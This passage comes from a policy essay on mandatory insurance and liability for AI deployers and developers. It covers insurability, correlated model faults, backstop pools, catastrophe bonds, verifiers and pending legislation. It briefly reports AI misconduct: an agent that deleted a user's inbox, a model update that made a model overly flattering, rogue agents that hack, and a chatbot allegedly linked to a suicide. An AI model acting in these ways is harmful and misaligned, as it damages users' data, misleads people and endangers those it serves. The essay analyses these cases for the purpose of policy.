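One limit may also have to cover several kinds of loss. If a policy has a single limit for cyber and AI losses, a ransomware attack could use it up and leave nothing for AI losses. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a product that avoids this by keeping a separate limit for each, with rules set in advance for dividing a loss that involves both.

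Cover may be thinnest when an AI company shares one policy limit with its customers. ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million voice agents. If a single fault affected all of them, a $50 million limit would provide less than $17 per agent. A business that relied on its supplier's policy could show a regulator a certificate for $50 million and still have almost nothing to pay the people it had harmed. To count towards a mandate, the business's share of the limit would have to be reserved so that other customers' claims couldn't use it up.

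## Would insurers sell the cover that a mandate requires?

A legislature can order a business to buy insurance, but insurers can usually decline to sell it. Suppose the law required our chemical firm to carry $95 million of cover and no insurer would offer that much. The mandate would then act as the kind of ban that Faure and Li feared, even though the legislature had not voted for one, and the firm would have to close. Society would lose $200,000 a year, because the firm earns $700,000 a year while its shut-off system and the remaining expected harm cost $500,000.

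Such a ban can be very effective. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so an uninsured tanker had almost nowhere to unload.

A business without insurance can lose money and customers, but it has to close only if a law or an essential customer requires the insurance. CSIS concludes that, for many American businesses, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited, which for AI is an exaggeration so far. OpenAI kept selling its models although it reportedly had no more than $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, far less than the claims against it. Anthropic kept selling its models after agreeing to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

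### Nine tests of an insurable risk

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Without systematic checks, nobody knows whether failures are random |
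| Maximum possible loss | No single event could overwhelm the insurer | Faulty code could disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and large-scale errors can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | Few records, and very different uses |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check customers' safeguards |
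| Adequate premiums | The price covers the claims, and customers can afford it | Small firms may not be able to pay |
| Coverage limits | Limits are high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is reasonably clear | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

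The Geneva Association found that generative AI did worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS's main findings list loss frequency instead of average loss, though its longer discussion agrees with the Geneva Association. The difference matters because the Geneva Association expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate their frequency. Time should therefore ease the frequency problem, but it won't reduce the maximum possible loss.

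The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate. It also rated generative AI as a whole, whereas a mandate would apply to particular uses. It found older kinds of AI, which do one narrow task such as classification, much easier to insure. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. An agent that can only open and close valves may be easier to insure than an office assistant that can attempt almost anything, even though the valve agent is more dangerous.

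Demand seems to be less of a problem than supply. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses in six countries, more than 90 per cent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. The Association found this surprisingly high and advised caution. Fewer than 40 per cent of the smallest firms, which are often the least able to pay damages, would pay that much. Businesses that had suffered severe AI failures were keener than others to insure, which is consistent with adverse selection.

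### What insurers were selling in 2026

By early August 2026, more than 60 American insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, had asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to CSIS. Most used the three standard forms that took effect in January. The Information, a news site, reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

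These figures show only how many insurers could withdraw cover. AIG, for instance, filed for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. The insurance broker Aon found that insurers were mostly changing policy wording and offering selected products rather than creating a broad new class of cover, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies separately, which can leave a loss that no policy covers.

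Berkley filed wording with regulators that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The neighbour whose house exploded could therefore lose the insurance money by blaming the AI agent in her complaint, even if a court later found that a person had misfiled the call. But if she doesn't mention the agent, she may have to omit her best evidence of carelessness.

In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was considering new standard exclusions for AI agents. These could affect a mandate more than the existing forms, which apply to systems that create "content or responses". A chemical firm could argue that an AI system's instruction to a valve is neither. The insurer would probably win that argument under an exclusion written for agents.

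CSIS supports its account of insurers retreating with a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance policy. About 80 per cent of the 112 combinations have no standard cover. But the Geneva Association adapted the table from a 2023 Aon document, so the table can't show what insurers have withdrawn since. Many of the gaps are also harmless, since an employment policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall. A victim needs only one policy to cover the harm. In the table, ordinary liability policies cover bodily injury and property damage, which would be the main concern of a mandate for dangerous uses, though the broadest of the new forms excludes both.

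Specialists have begun to sell the missing cover. As of early August 2026, Armilla offered up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. AXA XL had been selling an AI extension to its cyber policy since 2024, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to users of services such as ChatGPT. Our chemical firm would have to combine policies from several insurers to reach $95 million. Each insurer would also have to agree to cover a toxic cloud, whereas Armilla's product mainly covers inaccurate output, poor performance and breaches of regulations.

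In May 2026 the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", CSIS reports. They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. Insurers launched the new products without government help, which gives this view some support.

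Their argument is stronger for a voluntary market than for a compulsory one. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and during that time a company that could not find cover could still use computers. Under a mandate, a business without cover would have to stop using AI for high-risk purposes on the day the law took effect. Insurers would also have to cover the dangerous uses, not just the ones they found easiest to price.

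Nuclear power offers better evidence that insurers can price a new and dangerous technology. In the 1970s, with very little experience to go on, insurers estimated that a reactor would have one serious incident for every 400 years of operation. Trout reports that this was roughly right, while a government study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. But the insurers were judging a small number of reactors that changed slowly, and engineers could inspect each one.

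### When one fault reaches a thousand customers

An insurer might refuse to sell cover if all its customers could claim at once, even if it knew the exact odds of each claim. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy $10 million of cover, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident that costs the full $10 million. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totalling $100 million, but it could have to pay much more in a single year if the accidents have a common cause.

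| Cause of the accidents | Average claims per year | Claims in a one-in-200 year | Claims if a shared fault strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes, 1% chance for each business | $100 million | $190 million | No shared fault |
| One model fault that hits everyone, 1% chance | $100 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Separate mistakes at 0.9%, plus a shared fault at 0.1% | $100 million | $180 million | About $10 billion |

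The insurer needs about $90 million of capital on top of the money for expected claims in the first case, and $9.9 billion in the second. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year on that capital, the premium for each business, before expenses, rises from about $107,000 to $892,000, even though its chance of an accident is the same. Finding more customers would not help, because 2,000 businesses with the same model would produce $20 billion of claims.

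In the third case, which may be the most dangerous, the shared fault happens once in 1,000 years. An insurer that prepares only for the worst year in 200, the standard European rules aim for, can ignore it. It could hold $180 million, meet the rule and charge about $106,000, but if the fault occurred, victims would collect less than two cents per dollar owed. A mandate would therefore need to make insurers test themselves against the failure of a widely used model, rather than rely on the general solvency rule.

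An insurer's customers could all suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80 per cent of deployments, and a supplier can change a model for everyone overnight. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models too flattering, and reversed it about a week later. A bug in a popular agent tool could also hit many customers at once, as could a court ruling that makes thousands of businesses liable for something they had thought was lawful.

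Suppliers reduce the danger by running several families of models with different weaknesses and by fixing faults quickly, and many developers keep a rival supplier's model ready as a backup. But a backup helps more when a model stops working than when it gives a plausible wrong answer, because then nobody may notice the need to switch. When Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026, no fault of this kind had yet caused a major insured loss.

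Insurers reduce the danger by setting low policy limits and excluding failures at the company that supplies the model. Trout and colleagues recommend that exclusion for now. It makes sense for an insurer, but it conflicts with the purpose of a mandate. If the underlying model misread the message about gas, the neighbour would have no insurance to claim from, and neither would anyone else harmed by the same fault. A law could prohibit the exclusion to protect her, but then the property company might not find an insurer willing to cover it.

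The exclusion could also delay payment. To apply it, a claims adjuster would have to work out whether the model or the agent's builder was at fault, perhaps by giving the same message to the model without the builder's software. If the company had not kept detailed records, this might be impossible.

### Who pays above the insurers' limit?

Private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents on their own, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until 2065. Operators of large reactors must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, whoever caused it. Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, the maximum contribution has been about $158 million for each reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge, so roughly 95 reactors could raise nearly $16 billion. Trout and colleagues give a lower round figure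 of $13 billion. They describe the government as the third layer of cover, but the Act caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and commits Congress only to consider what further compensation to provide.

If an accident cost $4.5 billion, for example, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would share the other $4 billion, at about $42 million a reactor. The operator that caused it would pay no more per reactor than the careful ones. This creates moral hazard, because an operator with one reactor pays only about 1 per cent of the shared cost. Sharing the cost also gives every operator a reason to object to a reckless one, which partly offsets the moral hazard.

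Trout and colleagues sketch a similar tower for catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models, in which private money pays first and the government pays any losses beyond that. CSIS gives their figures as roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their diagram illustrative, so these sums don't show how much cover insurers would sell.

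If five developers had to fill a $20 billion pool, each would owe up to $4 billion and bear a fifth of the pooled damage. The owner of a single nuclear reactor bears about a ninety-fifth, so developers would have a stronger incentive to be careful than reactor owners do. That advantage disappears if the developer at fault cannot pay its share.

A fund for AI would also need to define which accidents it covers. Nuclear reactors are in known locations, but CSIS notes that businesses use AI models in millions of different processes. An unclear definition can be costly. After the NotPetya cyberattack struck the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024.

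A free government backstop leaves more moral hazard than a shared industry pool. Suppose taxpayers agreed to pay for any harm above our chemical firm's $50 million policy and its own $5 million. With the shut-off system in place, taxpayers would pay an expected $90,000 a year, and neither the firm nor its insurer would have any financial reason to reduce that sum. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the free American backstop for terrorism insurance has created moral hazard. They also argue that governments tend to rescue victims and important industries after a disaster anyway. If so, a formal promise may be better than an unspoken one, because the government can charge for it and require precautions. The fee would have to depend on the precautions, because a flat fee, like Michigan's charge for petrol tanks, would not reward them.

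Catastrophe bonds would raise the money for cover from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how they might work. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it. Because the full amount is set aside from the start, victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

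The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk. The yearly cost would therefore be 10 to 14 per cent of the cover. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2 per cent is a guess, and so is the price based on it. Even if the estimate is right, the bonds would add very little to a pool of $20 billion. At those rates our chemical firm would pay at least $9.5 million a year for $95 million of cover, so the bonds would be too expensive to help small firms that insurers had turned away.

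The moral hazard depends on what triggers the payment. If the bond pays when a court awards damages against one developer, investors will want to know how careful that developer is, but victims may wait years. A bond that pays when losses across the whole industry pass a set amount pays sooner and avoids arguments about blame, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. AI Frontiers suggests correcting this by charging each developer according to an independent safety score, which requires somebody to inspect the developers. Investors may be wary of either bond because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

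### Letting insurers see the risk

All these arrangements work better if someone can tell a careful firm from a careless one. With AI agents, even a thorough investigation may not establish what happened. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Nobody could easily reconstruct what it had done or why, because it left few records and may not behave the same way twice.

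A shared database of incidents would help insurers estimate how often things go wrong. CSIS proposes a voluntary one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and compulsory reports of severe incidents. The database would follow the American aviation system, which removes names from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires the most advanced AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

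American insurers can already pool their claims data legally, but they often prefer to keep it from competitors. The experience of anaesthetists suggests that insurers may be losing out by doing so. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers let anaesthetists study their confidential claims, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for cover. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better drugs and equipment may have contributed.

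A database must also record how much people use AI, because total incidents can rise even as incidents per unit of use fall. Without that record, the 978 per cent growth in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025 could look like a good reason to stop selling cover. AIUC estimates that from 2023 to 2025 recorded incidents doubled each year while use grew by about 350 per cent a year. If that is right, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over those two years. Trout and colleagues, who publish the estimate, warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The estimate also does not measure severity, which they think is rising.

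Technical standards affect what an insurer can learn about an individual customer. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against invented answers, such as filters that check answers against source material. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention invented answers. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while the international one may go five years between revisions. The specific requirements and frequent revisions make AIUC-1 more useful to an insurer but more burdensome for the customer, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge in their AIUC-led report.

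Tests are better at measuring common failures than rare ones. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. An agent that passed that many without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 2,000. At that rate, an agent making 100 decisions a day about chemical valves would make a mistake about every three weeks. An insurer would therefore want to know what happens after a mistake, especially whether the shut-off system works, and a certificate for the agent alone cannot show that.

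A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department license up to five independent verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027. The state will decide which harms AI businesses should prevent, and the organisations will work out how to check that they do. Businesses can choose whether to take part, and those that pass can use the result as evidence if they are sued. The pilot has no results yet, so the case for such verifiers rests on argument.

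Much of that argument comes from Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea. The senator behind Connecticut's law used Fathom's framework, and Fathom sponsored the CSIS study, which recommends licensed verifiers. The AIUC-led report has many co-authors, including a member of Fathom. The agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear, though their ties to Fathom don't make the idea wrong.

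Gabriel Weil objects that AI companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, and so could shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that the state could withdraw a verifier's licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio proposals would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but the verifier would still depend on the company for its fee.

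A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms its certificate covers. This might make insurance cheaper without making AI safer. If the presumption defeated half of valid claims, the insurer could cut its premium by about half, and the victims would bear those losses themselves.

### Should insurers decide which uses go ahead?

Under a mandate, an underwriter who refused to cover a use could stop a business that no official had found unsafe. CSIS acknowledges that voters cannot remove insurers and that state regulators generally do not tell insurers which risks to accept. It argues in defence that legislators are often too slow to regulate new technology, while insurers must respond quickly or lose money. This is a good argument for letting insurers set conditions, but it is less persuasive as a case for letting them block a use entirely.

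The main problem is that an insurer pays for the harm a use causes but receives little of the benefit. Suppose a hospital's triage software prevents ten deaths a year and causes one. The insurer pays for the one death and earns only what the hospital can afford to add to its premium for the ten lives saved. If the insurer suspects that the software might cause five deaths, it may refuse cover, even though patients would still be safer with it. A medical regulator, by contrast, can weigh the deaths against the lives saved.

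Competition limits this power, since a firm that one insurer rejects can try another. It helps less when most insurers use the same standard exclusions or depend on the same few reinsurers. The law could also lower the required amount of cover to what insurers will sell, as it does for rocket launches, but the public would then bear more of the risk.

The state could instead make sure that somebody sells the cover. Trout's fallback for catastrophic risks is a jointly run insurer that the industry would more or less have to support. In China, government guidelines issued in March 2026 encourage insurers to cover AI and call for a national reserve to support them. A guaranteed seller would attract customers that other insurers had rejected, so it would need the power to inspect them and turn the worst away. A public body could hear appeals, which would return the final decision to the government.

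A mandate should therefore require any insurer that refuses cover to tell the regulator why. If the insurer refused because an inspector found that the chemical firm's shut-off system did not work, the firm should stay closed until it fixes the system. If the insurer refuses everything that involves AI, the regulator learns nothing about the depot from the refusal, and should be able to let the firm operate under temporary conditions while it looks for cover.

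## Who should have to buy the cover, the deployer or the developer?

Dattani talked about insuring deployments, which suggests that the business using an AI system would buy the policy. But that business seldom built the model, and a fault in the model may have caused the accident. The choice of buyer affects safety as well as fairness, because a premium can only encourage precautions that the buyer is able to take.

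### What the deployer controls

The property company decided to let an AI agent answer emergency calls. The company knew the building used gas, and it could have tested the agent on emergencies or kept a person on the night desk. The developer of the underlying model probably did not know that the model was reading tenants' messages. Similarly, the chemical firm knows what is in its tanks and how many people live nearby, and only the firm can install the shut-off system.

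Deployers also make specific promises to customers. Whoever built Air Canada's chatbot could not have known the airline's bereavement fare rules unless the airline supplied them. A Munich court reasoned similarly when it held Google responsible for false AI summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026), the court treated the summaries as above all an expression of Google's business activities. Google had also built the model, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a company that rents one.

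Making the developer insure everything would also make it harder to charge businesses according to the danger they create. Suppose a developer paid $100 million a year to insure all its customers' accidents and spread the cost evenly over a million businesses. The copywriting firm would pay $100 for dangers it does not create. The chemical firm would also pay $100, with or without a shut-off system, so it would have no financial reason to install one. The developer could charge more for dangerous uses, but it would have to find out what each customer does, which is the job of the customer's own insurer.

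### What the developer controls

Deployers cannot retrain the model, and frontier developers alone control its design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. This is the main argument for holding those developers liable in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of a model bill from an advocacy group.

Suppose 100 chemical depots, each with a shut-off system, use the same model to run their valves. Each has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of a $100 million accident. Half of that risk comes from a fault in the model that the shut-off systems cannot catch, and the developer could remove the fault by spending $3 million a year on extra tests. The tests would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year across the 100 depots. No single depot would pay for them, because each depot's share of the benefit is only $100,000 a year.

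Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and they generally want that party to be liable. Trout assumes that for AI this is the developer. He thinks scholars are coming to agree, with a range of caveats, but he leaves the argument to others. In the depot example the assumption is only partly right, because the depot is the least-cost avoider for some accidents and the developer is for others.

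Dividing the damages can work in such a case. Suppose both companies are fully insured at premiums that reflect their risk. The shut-off system costs $300,000 and prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so a depot will install it if the depot bears more than 37.5 per cent of the damages. The developer will run its tests if it bears more than 30 per cent. An equal split would lead both companies to take their precautions. If one company bore all the damages, the other would have no financial reason to take its own. Courts would rarely have such exact figures, but in this example any split that leaves the depot with between 37.5 and 70 per cent would work.

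There is often a third company between the developer and the deployer. The property company's agent came from a builder that had rented the model and written the instructions for sorting calls. The builder could correct the misfiling for all its customers at once, but it may be a start-up with few assets. According to a summary of the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, each for a share that reflects its contribution to the harm. A victim could then collect from the others if the builder went bankrupt. But according to the same summary, only frontier developers will be liable, so it is unclear whether the builder would be.

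### Twelve months of fees

Contracts already divide the risk, mostly in the developer's favour. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid it in the twelve months before the event. CSIS reports that Anthropic and other suppliers offer comparable terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, but they make no such promise about injuries, deaths, defamation or what an agent does on its own.

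A depot that pays $50,000 a year for the model can recover at most $50,000 from the developer after a $100 million accident. The fault in the model causes an accident at one of the 100 depots about once every ten years, so the developer would pay an average of $5,000 a year in customers' claims and would not spend $3 million on tests to avoid them.

The cap does not bind the townspeople, who never signed the contract. They can sue the developer directly, but they would generally have to show that the model was defective or the developer careless, and the depot is easier to sue. The cap therefore matters most when the depot's insurer has paid them and tries to recover the money from the developer. An insurer normally has only the rights its customer had, so the same $50,000 limit would apply. Britain's law on automated vehicles seems to avoid this problem, because it lets the insurer recover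 from anyone who would have been liable to the victim.

CSIS says that even large deployers routinely accept terms from AI suppliers that they would refuse from any other vendor, because so few companies supply the best models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in a December 2025 study that standard clauses shift liability from large AI vendors towards small and medium-sized firms. Developers reasonably argue that they cannot price the risk of uses they cannot see. If a supplier accepted $100 million of liability in return for a $50,000 fee from a chemical depot, it would soon stop selling to such customers.

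Some bills would override the caps. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". Without caps, developers would owe far more, so it would matter more whether they were insured.

### Trout's two mandates

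Trout compares two ways of writing a mandate, one of which he thinks would be nearly useless.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents to customers | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
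| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic harm from widespread AI agents |
| Acceptable insurers | Few restrictions | A high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Trout expects several large insurers to compete for the business a broad mandate would create. They would do a little analysis in advance and then learn about the risk from claims. With so many small customers, they would spend little on preventing accidents at any one of them. The richest developers would use captive insurers. An industry insider told Trout that if the law stopped insurers from excluding catastrophes, insurers might at best form a working group and at worst give the task to someone who is already busy. Trout does see one benefit, which is that insurers would move faster to separate AI policies,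 so businesses would know better what their policies covered.

The narrow mandate would change more, because existing policies fall far short of its limits. After talking with insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars at high prices, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The plan therefore depends on the mutual or the compulsory joint insurer he proposes. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, and the developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do in their industry. The law could also require it to search systematically for new threats. If the law made the developer alone liable for these catastrophes, insurers would not have to hold capital against the same accident under several companies' policies, which should lower the premium.

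Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model, according to CSIS. But American law requires the company that runs a reactor to buy the insurance, not the one that designed it, so the nuclear precedent doesn't show that AI developers in particular should buy it. Both plans do have a small number of buyers, reactor operators in one and AI developers in the other, and an insurer can study each buyer closely.

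Trout works for AIUC. He says the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research and AIUC did not fund it. He also thanks Dattani for comments. His conclusion does not obviously help his employer, because a broad mandate would send AIUC far more customers than a narrow one. However, a new mutual would need technical standards of the kind AIUC sells.

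### A replacement for the tiers, or another tier on top?

Trout's criticism does not refute deployment-based tiers. He was asking what would make the leading developers safer, and a $2 million policy for a property manager has little to do with that. His narrow mandate would not help the neighbour, because a $1.5 million gas explosion is not a catastrophe he would name. Nor would the mandate persuade the chemical firm to install its shut-off system.

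Lawmakers could also correct most of the faults he finds in the broad mandate without moving the duty to developers. The law could require a financially strong insurer and forbid policies from excluding the accidents they are meant to cover. Dattani's division would already leave out most small accidents to customers.

One remaining objection is that insurers pay little attention to small policies. The depot's $95 million of cover is close to the level at which, according to Trout's evidence, insurers examine a customer carefully. The property manager's $2 million is far below that level, so its insurer might only send a questionnaire. A mandate on deployers would therefore probably prevent more accidents at depots than in apartment blocks, though it could compensate victims in both.

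The narrow mandate makes more sense as the top tier of a broader scheme. Low-risk users would need no policy, high-risk deployers would insure against accidents in their own setting, and frontier developers would insure against catastrophes no matter who was using the model. The top tier could also cover harm a model causes during its developer's internal testing, which a rule tied to deployment would not cover.

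This arrangement could leave a gap between the deployers' cover and the developer's. If a model misfiled gas calls in 300 buildings, the deployers' insurers might refuse to pay because their policies exclude faults in the model, while the developer's insurer might argue that 300 separate explosions did not count as a catastrophe. To close the gap, the law would have to require the developer's policy to start where the deployers' policies stop.

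### Where the law is putting liability

Weil and Arnold warn that insurance will not work without liability, and this applies to the choice of buyer too. If the law makes developers liable but the mandate requires deployers to insure, much of the cover will be held by deployers who are not liable for the harm.

In Europe, liability is moving towards developers, but less far than the European Commission once planned. The Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, remains. It treats software and AI systems as products and holds their makers strictly liable if a defect causes harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, an unsigned web article. The law professor Andrea Bertolini, whom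 CSIS quotes, thinks the revision keeps the limitations that made the old directive "largely ineffective". The old directive, from 1985, led to few cases, and fewer still succeeded.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make the creators of AI liable for it. But Bessent was relying on existing law, which has not settled who is liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or on how careful a developer has to be.

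The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts alone. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that the law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), he has since called for three changes to the law. Some courts are acting without new legislation. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide.

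On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (news release, Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. If the draft became law, requiring only deployers to buy cover would leave many of these claims uninsured.

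Other proposals spread liability more widely. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

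The AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable for misusing a system or changing it without authorisation. But a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers would thus be a backup for developers that could not pay, and they would be needed less often if the law also required developers to carry insurance.

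Published descriptions of these American proposals mention no duty to buy insurance, and the AI LEAD Act's table of contents has no heading for one. Accounts of two proposals focused on dangerous models don't mention one either. Senate negotiators want a duty of care and a power to block unsafe releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft bill would require testing and outside evaluation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). A less widely reported bill may contain a mandate. But a company made liable by any of these proposals could apparently still go uninsured, so the judgment-proof problem would remain for smaller companies.

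### The burden on small firms

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI. A mandate on deployers would put much of the cost on them. If an insurer spends $10,000 examining how a clinic uses triage software, that equals 1 per cent of annual revenue for a clinic that earns $1 million, but is trivial for a hospital group. The clinic may also struggle to find an insurer. CSIS points out that insurers find it easier to cover a business that controls its own model, because they can check how it was trained and tested. A business that rents its model can show them little of this. Small firms might therefore buy from the largest suppliers, whose products insurers know best, which would make it harder for new suppliers to compete.

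A mandate on developers would spare the clinic the paperwork but not the cost, because developers would raise their prices. It could also put small developers out of business. A policy with a $2 billion limit would cost $120 million a year at 6 per cent of the limit, the low end of Trout's range for catastrophic cover. Trout put the annual revenue of Cohere, a Canadian developer, at about $100 million in mid-2025, and that of Mistral, a French rival, at about $30 million. Both have probably grown since, but a flat requirement would still be a far heavier burden for them than for Google.

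For this reason Trout would apply his mandate only to developers at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute sets a similar limit for liability, covering only general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Trout suggests that if a mandate did apply to smaller developers, the required cover could scale with their activity. A developer with a fiftieth of a leading rival's business would then need $40 million of cover instead of $2 billion, and at the same premium rate would pay $2.4 million a year.

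Requiring cover in proportion to a firm's activity would be affordable, but activity is a poor guide to the size of the worst accident. A firm with one depot can poison a town as badly as a firm with ten. If it had to carry only a tenth as much cover, the town would go largely uncompensated. The firm with ten depots has about ten times as many chances of an accident, so it should pay a higher premium, but each firm needs enough cover for the worst accident it could cause. A developer whose model has few users likewise needs enough cover for a disaster if one of them could use the model to cause it.

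A mutual could handle this better than a sliding requirement. Small developers could pay in proportion to their use and still be covered for the full $2 billion. The large members would subsidise the small ones to some extent, and would want a say in how the small ones test their models. That might make the small developers safer, but it would also give their biggest competitors power over them.

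### Could they share one policy?

A single policy, like the kind American launch law requires, could cover the deployer, the agent's builder and the developer together. The insurer would then be covering both sides of the developer's contract, so the cap in that contract would no longer matter to it.

A shared policy could also reward precautions better than dividing the damages does. If one insurer covered all 100 depots and the developer, it would save $800,000 a year for every shut-off system and $10 million from the developer's tests. It could pass each saving on to the company whose precaution produced it. Under an equal split of damages, each company would gain only half of the saving from its precaution.

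But this works only if the insurer adjusts what each company pays. If the depots paid the whole premium, the developer would have free cover and no reason to run the tests. The depots would also have to use the same insurer. If ten insurers covered ten depots each, the tests would save each insurer $1 million, and none of them would pay $3 million for the tests alone. They would have to split the cost, but rival insurers have been reluctant to cooperate on sharing claims data. An insurer that did cover every depot would face the largest possible loss if the model failed at all of them at once.

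Separate policies that fit together may therefore be more practical. The deployer's insurer could pay the victim first, whatever the cause, and then recover the developer's share from the developer's insurer under a formula fixed in advance. The law would have to stop the twelve-month cap from blocking that recovery. Otherwise the deployer's insurer would pay for model faults that neither it nor the deployer could fix.
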